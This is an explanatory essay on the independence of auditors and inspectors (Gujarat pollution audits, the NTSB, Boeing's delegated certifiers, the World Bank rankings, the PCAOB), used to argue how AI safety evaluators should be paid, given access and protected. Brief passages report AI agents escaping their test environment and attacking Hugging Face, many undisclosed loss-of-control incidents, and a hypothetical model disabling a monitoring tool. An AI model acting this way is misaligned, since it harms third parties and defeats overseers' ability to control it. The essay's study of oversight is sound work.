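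Research on how fees affect audit quality is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported in 2002 that companies buying more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. In the same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no sign that consulting fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. The effect is hard to isolate because auditors can learn where a company's problems are through consulting, which helps them detect problems even if it makes them less willing to report them. Almost every company in these studies also chose and paid its own auditor, so the studies can compare large fees with small ones but cannot show what would happen if someone else hired the auditor.

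### Bias without corruption

The auditors in Gujarat made numbers up, but Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore thought the greater danger in financial auditing came from honest people. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) describes two of their experiments. In one, they gave participants the same information about a fictional company that was for sale, and had some act as the seller's auditors and others as the buyer's. They asked for each person's private estimate of the company's value and promised a reward for accuracy. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher, on average, than the buyer's auditors did.

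In the other experiment, 139 professional auditors judged a set of ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for another firm that did business with it. Nobody had paid them anything or threatened to fire them. These were brief exercises with made-up clients. In a real audit, reviewers and working papers might correct some of the bias, but auditors also know their clients for years, which might make it worse.

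Deliberate misreporting and sincere bias need different remedies. A bonus for accuracy can persuade people to stop reporting numbers they know are false, but it helps less when they sincerely interpret the evidence in the client's favor. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat appears to have made auditors more truthful, whereas the reward in the valuation experiment left a large bias in place.

Telling readers about the conflict does not fix it either. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

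Much of an AI evaluator's work leaves room for this kind of bias. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring tool while repairing some software. It may have been evading oversight, or it may have thought the tool was part of the fault. An evaluator who has spent six months working beside the model's developers, and likes them, could lean toward the innocent explanation without noticing. Regularly bringing in new evaluators would help, though they would know less about how the company works.

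### Who pays the AI evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and took no payment from OpenAI. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR raised $71 million from donors in six months. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and groups connected with effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

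Critics say this is not enough. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Several METR employees used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That is hard to avoid when most people with the necessary skills have worked at these companies, but evaluators may find it hard to think badly of former colleagues.

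Donors can also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction. If they give because they fear AI, an evaluator that depends on them may gain from alarming results. Readers should allow for this as they would for a company's money. A finding is more convincing when it goes against the bias that the evaluator's funding would be likely to create, such as a reassuring finding from an evaluator whose donors expect bad news or a damaging one from an evaluator paid by the company.

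Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with access comparable to an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic said that Accenture would test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic also said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, an admission that Stanciuc (2026) focused on in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

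Besides the evaluation contract, Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so a report that damaged confidence in Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's sales.

Reputation gives Accenture a reason to be honest. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was also tiny. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm and broke away before the scandal, so it has better reason than most to remember it.)

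On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they want evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Accenture appears not to meet the condition about other business. The letter's minimum conditions would still let a company choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. Even with a flat fee, an evaluator hoping for another contract has a reason to please the company.

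The same conflict affects some of the businesses that score AI models on private tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that the developers they score may also be their clients.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* calls all four good choices, but OpenAI selected them itself.

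### Free work still needs permission

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it. METR needs access to models before release and enough computing time to test them, and it gets both from the companies it evaluates. The May 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. By withholding access, an AI company can end an unpaid evaluator's work about as easily as a factory in Gujarat could once replace its auditor.

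Access can also come with conditions. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in a field with no uniform rules.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and changing who pays the evaluators would not fix that.

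### Other ways to pay

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10–50 million a year at the time, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their most basic audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, so $10 million a year would pay for at least 16 of these audits. Rotation would do more good under this plan than it did in Gujarat before the reform, where each plant chose its own next auditor.

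The weak point is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, but they would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the founders together and provide the initial funding. A company that disliked a report could also stop contributing, which a compulsory levy would prevent. American listed companies already pay such a levy to support the board that oversees their auditors, although they still choose the auditors themselves.

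Insurers have a better reason to want the truth, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less to AI companies that accept credible evaluations.

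This works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer pays only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and better inspection would halve a yearly risk of one in 1,000. The inspection is worth $50 million a year to everyone combined but only $500,000 to the insurer, about the price of one basic audit. Koivula and Tlaie accept that systemic risks are hard to insure and call for stronger liability laws. Those laws would help, but only up to the amount the company and its insurer can pay.

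| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The company | The company | The evaluator wants another contract |
| Donations | The evaluator offers and the company accepts | Donors | The company can refuse access, and donors have views of their own |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Companies, by formula | Companies may influence the fund or stop paying |
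| Insurance | The insurer | The company, through its premium | The insurer has little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
| Levy and assignment by a regulator | The regulator | Companies, by law | The regulator needs expertise and protection from political pressure |

Having a regulator assign the inspector is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it is the only arrangement in the table in which the law could also compel a company to give access. A contributor to Fortune (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act, an American bill that would have outside experts judge companies' safety frameworks, because it would create a market for independent verification. But as New York's testing stations illustrate, such a market will reward leniency if the companies under inspection are the customers.

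Random assignment would be harder with AI evaluators than with pollution auditors. More than 30 firms were auditing plants in the Gujarat experiment, and they all did much the same job. There are only a handful of capable AI evaluators, and they specialise. A regulator that chose at random between Apollo and Goodfire might get a test of deception when it needed someone to examine a model's internal workings. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even after its fundraising, so more money will not quickly solve the shortage.

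For now there is no such regulator in the United States. The accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and calls for them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company could still give up some control by letting an outside body choose the evaluator, fixing the fee in advance, and signing a non-renewable contract of two or three years that it cannot cancel over an unwelcome finding. An evaluator with no hope of renewal has less reason to please the company but also less reason to work hard, so a second team should repeat a randomly chosen part of its work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

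## Who should receive the findings, and who may change them?

An evaluator with a fixed fee and a contract that nobody can cancel still has to give its report to someone. Depending on who that is, the recipient or a superior may be able to delay, edit, suppress or ignore the report.

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality gives reporting a single probability, but several people often have to approve a finding before it is reported. If four managers must approve it in turn and each approves 90% of unwelcome findings, only 66% reach the audience. If the inspector also has a second route, through four different managers who are just as likely to approve, 88% reach the audience by at least one route. These figures assume that the managers decide independently. A chief executive who pressures all eight removes most of the second route's benefit.

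| Inspector | Who receives the findings | What can happen to an unwelcome one |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB accident investigators | A five-member board, then the public | Regulators and companies can ignore it, but they can't stop its publication |
| Boeing employees certifying aircraft for the US regulator, before 2019 | Boeing managers, then the regulator | Boeing could fail to pass it on, and the regulator's managers could overrule it |
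| World Bank staff who ranked countries' business rules | The Bank's management, then the public | Managers could have the data changed before publication |
| Auditors of American listed companies | A committee of directors, then shareholders | The directors can ignore a private warning, but managers can't rewrite the auditor's published opinion |

### Reports that nobody has to obey

When Congress created the NTSB in 1967, it placed the board in the new Department of Transportation. That department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules and decisions the board would often have to criticize. A 1974 law fully separated the NTSB from the department in April 1975, on the reasoning that no agency can properly investigate a department it belongs to.

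Separation protects what the board writes, but nobody has to act on it. In June 1972 a badly latched cargo door blew out of a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Within weeks the NTSB correctly identified the problem and publicly recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA did not order the changes and left the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to improve the door voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed near Paris on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the improvements, and 346 people died.

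The board still has no power to regulate, for good reason. If it wrote the safety rules, it would end up investigating crashes those rules had failed to prevent. To partly make up for the board's lack of power, the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB says recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, but that figure counts easy and hard ones alike and doesn't show how long adoption took.

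NTSB staff draft the report and the board members can change it, but on major accidents the members normally debate and vote in public. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That leaves dismissal as the one way to put pressure on the board from above. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who sued on the grounds that the law allows dismissal only for cause.

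Companies, unions and the FAA can join an NTSB investigation as parties if they can supply technical experts. The board does not admit lawyers or insurers. The parties' experts help establish the facts by examining wreckage and records alongside the investigators. They take no part in the analysis, but the parties can submit proposed conclusions, which the board puts in its public file so that anyone can see which explanation a company argued for.

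A party to an investigation can lose privileges if it tries to influence public accounts of the accident. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters non-public details of the investigation into a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to investigative information.

After studying the party system at the NTSB's request, the research organization RAND warned in 1999 that companies facing lawsuits have a strong interest in what investigators conclude, and that the board did not have enough expertise of its own to check them. American law reduces that interest somewhat by barring the board's conclusions from civil suits for damages. But the factual reports can still be used in court, so companies have good reason to care which facts go into them.

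### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for certification work for decades. Until 2009, the FAA individually appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they dealt directly with the agency's engineers. Then the FAA gave Boeing an "organization designation authorization", which let the company select and manage the people who checked its designs on the government's behalf. They did much the same job, but their warnings now normally went to a Boeing manager first.

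The 737 MAX was certified under this arrangement. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Official reviews found that important information about Boeing's MCAS had not reached the people who needed it. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted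 MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators led by former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart also found signs of undue pressure.

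Some warnings did reach the FAA, but it did not act on them. Its own specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. According to the House report, Boeing objected and FAA managers sided with the company.

Other reviews blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, had told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. That is a serious objection to abolishing delegation, but a much weaker one to changing whom the delegated employees report to.

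In December 2020, Congress chose the cheaper remedy of letting company employees keep doing the delegated work, while giving the FAA a say over who they were and making it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Three years later, an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Boeing still set these employees' salaries and ranked them for layoffs.

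### Seven places for China

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared about their positions, and they also owned the Bank, so the staff who compiled the ranking reported to managers who answered to the countries being ranked.

In June 2020 employees reported internally that somebody had tampered with the data. The Bank suspended the series that August and later found irregularities in the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the 2020 edition. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible.

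In September 2021, the law firm WilmerHale reported that a draft of the World Bank's 2018 Doing Business report had ranked China 85th, down from 78th a year earlier. Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking, and the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital. WilmerHale said the ranking team came under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and her adviser Simeon Djankov. The team changed some of China's data, and the published report ranked China 78th. WilmerHale also said Djankov had pressed for better Saudi results in the 2020 edition. Saudi Arabia also paid the Bank for advisory services.

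Georgieva, who by then ran the International Monetary Fund, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 edition, said Georgieva had never pressed him to change data and that the lawyers had reported only half of what he told them. In October 2021 the IMF's board concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her on. The dispute over who applied pressure, and how much, doesn't vindicate the published ranking, because the Bank's own review had already moved China back to 85th.

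The World Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released WilmerHale's report. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can recompute the scores. That would expose a manager who changed a country's score, but not one who changed the answers it was based on. To catch changes to the answers, the Bank would need a permanent log of every edit and who asked for it.

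WilmerHale also found that staff doubted the changes but feared retaliation if they objected. China's altered position had been public for more than two years by the time anyone reported the problem.

### An auditor's ways around management

Company auditors have more ways to report an unwelcome finding over a manager's objections. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, a listed company's auditor reports to an audit committee of directors who are independent of management. The committee hires the auditor, sets its fee and hears its disagreements with the managers who prepared the accounts.

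A committee can still ignore the findings it receives. Senate investigators found that Arthur Andersen had told Enron's audit committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting practices carried a high risk, but the directors did not press the matter.

The auditor therefore also reports to shareholders, in a short opinion whose text the auditor controls, while management controls the text of the accounts. Auditors issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer when they object to part of the accounts or can't get enough evidence. These have particular force in the United States, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't accept a listed company's accounts with either attached, so the company has to correct the accounts or produce the evidence. Most of the effect probably comes from the threat of such an opinion, and outsiders never see that threat.

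If an auditor finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and managers fail to deal with it, American law sets out an escalation with very short deadlines:

1. The auditor reports its conclusion to the full board of directors.
2. The company has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor proof that it has done so.
3. If the proof doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its report, whether or not it also resigns.

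The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the contents of that report. Auditors have rarely used the procedure, which may mean that it works as a deterrent or that they avoid reaching the conclusion that triggers it.

An auditor can also resign. The company must announce the departure within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the auditor writes a public letter saying whether that disclosure is accurate. In October 2024 Ernst & Young left the server maker Super Micro Computer, saying it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The share price fell by about a third in one day. A board-appointed committee later reported no evidence of misconduct, and a new auditor approved the accounts in February 2025, though the company acknowledged serious weaknesses in its financial controls. A company can't easily hide a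 resignation when the auditor gives reasons, but the resignation only warns readers of a possible problem and doesn't prove there is one.

OpenAI has borrowed part of this arrangement. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. Transluce, one of the four evaluators OpenAI signed up in November 2026, can also take disputes directly to that committee. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a finding from the directors. But an audit committee hires its auditor, while OpenAI itself made this agreement and must approve each member of Transluce's team. The agreement, as Transluce describes it, also doesn't require the committee to tell a regulator or the public what it learns.

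### The OpenAI dismissals

Some employees at Boeing and the World Bank knew what was wrong long before any outsider did. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two of its employees also reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast, according to a letter from House Democrats described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. An evaluator who had heard the same warning could have asked to see the monitoring.

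Suppose ten employees know of a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, that 89% drops to 40%.

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers on 1 October 2026 worries supporters of outside evaluators. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, attribute their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and says the company gave him that reason verbally but put nothing in writing. The third, Jasmine Wang, says the company cited her access to an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations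 went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news site described the secret design of OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September, the company started looking for the leaker. Its security staff suspected that three of its researchers had passed design details to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found self-deleting chats with Greenblatt on some of the phones, in the encrypted messaging app Signal.

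METR had hired Greenblatt, a suspected recipient of leaks, as a contractor to help read the logs of the attack, which made him part of the team Korbak was supposed to be helping. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and the three deny giving any to anyone outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the one proposal he shared. Wang says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to the executive's email, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. It also said Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

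In Korbak's case, the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Discussing the investigation over an unapproved app could be both what OpenAI calls mishandling information and what he calls communicating with METR. OpenAI and Korbak mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether OpenAI would have enforced them against someone less outspoken. Deleted messages can't establish what he disclosed. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but it did not describe the breach, so outsiders cannot assess it.

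In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three had asked for, among other things, clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz replies that a company would say so whether or not it meant it, and that only actions that required a sacrifice from it could reassure the remaining staff.

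Constantin reports that on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) recounts that whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, a group of senators asked whether the company followed the ban on retaliation that it imposed on its own suppliers.

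### What protected channels would require

Aviation has had a working system for confidential reports since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, killing 92 people. A United crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA then invited confidential reports, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving them. NASA removes the names before passing anything on, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

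An AI company could apply the same principle by letting staff talk to evaluators over a system that the company approves but cannot read. The evaluator would keep the messages under seal. If the company suspected a leak, an outside examiner could search the messages for trade secrets and report only whether any had been shared. With this system, Korbak would not have needed Signal, and OpenAI would have had a record to check his denial against.

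Staff also need to know in advance what they may say. Hindustan Times describes Anthropic's rule for METR, under which employees should share information unless it falls into an excluded category, such as the design of Anthropic's models. This is clearer than leaving each employee to guess, but it excludes a subject that matters to safety. A model's design affects whether anyone can follow its reasoning, which was the dismissed OpenAI researchers' concern.

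The evaluator, rather than the company, should choose whom to interview, and no manager should be present. METR proposed private staff interviews in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is more restrictive. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If OpenAI leaves out the employees who know about a problem, Apollo cannot interview them, even if they are willing to talk.

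Apollo also can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the evaluators. OpenAI can therefore block any claim that rests on testimony alone. There is a reasonable case for the restriction, since an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a good inspector treats a tip as a reason to look for records. Apollo's right to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something helps, as long as saying so doesn't reveal who spoke.

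Employees who are punished anyway need a neutral body to hear the dispute. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee of a listed company who is dismissed after reporting fraud need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person without the report. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that the employee need not also prove that the employer intended to retaliate. A similar rule for AI evaluators would still let a company dismiss someone who leaked its designs, but the company would have to show its evidence to a judge.

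California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so an employee is safer taking a concern to the government than to an evaluator working on site.

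Authorities can also compel answers that evaluators can only request. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has tested that allegation. If it is accurate, anyone relying on the company's public statements knew of at most about a third of the incidents.

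## Who checks the inspector?

A regulator that receives an auditor's report still has to decide whether the auditor did the work properly. American accounting firms used to check this by reviewing one another. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean review. In July 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms instead, and some people now want a similar body for AI auditors.

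### What the inspectors look at

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the firm has no say. They read the working papers for selected parts of each audit, usually the hardest or riskiest, and interview the people who did the work. If they still suspect a problem after discussing it with the firm, they describe it on a comment form. The firm can reply in writing before the board decides whether to include the problem in its report.

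The most serious kind of audit failure in these reports, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The opinion may still have been correct. Aobdia, an accounting researcher, points out that inspectors can fault poor work even when the company's accounts are clean. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are clean, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

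*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This figure offers limited reassurance, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds an actual error, and inspectors who cannot open the company's books are poorly placed to find one.

Before publication, the firm has 30 days to challenge the draft. It can then ask the SEC, which oversees the board, to review the findings. The published report describes deficient audits without naming the companies audited. Criticisms of the firm's own quality controls stay secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but when a firm doesn't, the public can wait years to find out. Criticisms of Ernst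 & Young (EY) from the 2020 inspections became public only in March 2025 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row*).

A deficiency is not in itself an offence, but inspectors can refer a case to the board's enforcement staff. The board can then fine auditors, bar individuals or revoke a firm's registration, without which the firm cannot audit listed companies. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 33 completed cases about audit work in 2025, with fines totalling $17.6 million. About one in five sanctioned firms lost their registration temporarily or permanently.

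### Why the deficiency rate is not an error rate

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares the latest results for the six largest American firms, released in August 2026, with those from earlier years.

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
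| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four's combined rate had been only 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the rate for all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and an estimated 39% in 2024. Smaller firms do worse, with an estimated rate of 61% in 2024 among those that are outside the global networks and inspected every three years.

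None of these figures is the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors deliberately favor audits that are more likely to have problems. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits, of which 48 were chosen for risk, 12 at random, and four by a team studying particular topics. The split was the same in 2024, when 18 audits were deficient and 17 of those had been chosen for risk. So about a third of the audits chosen for risk that year were deficient, compared with at most one of the 12 chosen at random.

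Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 35% of the risky audits and 6% of the others are deficient, the firm has 89 deficient audits, or about 9%. An inspector who examines 48 risky audits and 12 others will, on average, find about 29% of them deficient. If the inspector examines 24 risky audits and 36 others the next year, the rate will fall to about 18%, even though the firm's work has not improved.

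The random picks avoid this bias, but there are too few of them to learn much from. None of EY's 12 in 2025 was deficient. By the reasoning used earlier for AI transcripts, up to 22% of its audits could still be deficient, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 5%, inspectors would need 59 random picks without a deficiency, almost as many audits as they now examine at EY in total. Risk-based selection is a sensible way to catch bad audits, but the board learns much less from it about how common they are.

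### The board since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed that provision, but the SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, then overhauled the board. Erica Williams, the chair since 2022, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC (2026) then approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

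Enforcement slowed sharply after Williams left. The board completed 33 cases about audit work in 2025, 28 of them before the departure and only five after it, according to Cornerstone Research. The SEC is setting up its own group to pursue auditors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. But the group intends to concentrate on fundamental failures, such as an audit without the required second reviewer, so it is no substitute for routine inspection.

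The board is also changing what it inspects. Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on the systems firms use to control audit quality (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). A board member argued that this would allow the board to employ fewer inspectors (PCAOB, *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*). In September 2026 the board voted to relax QC 1000, its new standard for these systems (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC has approved the changes, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

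There is a reasonable case for this, because a better system can improve thousands of audits, while correcting one file may improve only that audit. But inspectors need to read files to find out whether anyone follows the system. If they read fewer of them, deficiency rates will become even less informative.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest rates. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% was random. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14–17%. He also notes that the board dated EY's report nine weeks after Deloitte's and KPMG's, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. He suspects that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. EY's rate fell the most, and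 both the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant used to work there.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, and some evidence is against it. Thomson Reuters reported that the board's acting chair had described improved preliminary results for 2025 before Logothetis took over, so the new board can't be responsible for the whole fall. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A shift toward random picks can't explain that result, because EY's mix of random and risk-based picks did not change, although the inspectors may have chosen easier audits within the risk-based group.

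But a sudden improvement at all four firms is also hard to believe without a better explanation than the board has given. Audit regulators worldwide reported problems in slightly more inspected audits in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The draft reports would show whether anyone removed findings. The law keeps these drafts from the public, but Kramer points out that the firms may disclose their own findings to the audit committees of the companies they audit, and those committees should ask for them.

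### Do inspections improve audits?

Even a real fall in the deficiency rate might mean only that firms have learned what inspectors look for. Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of inspection elsewhere, such as in the warnings auditors give about their clients.
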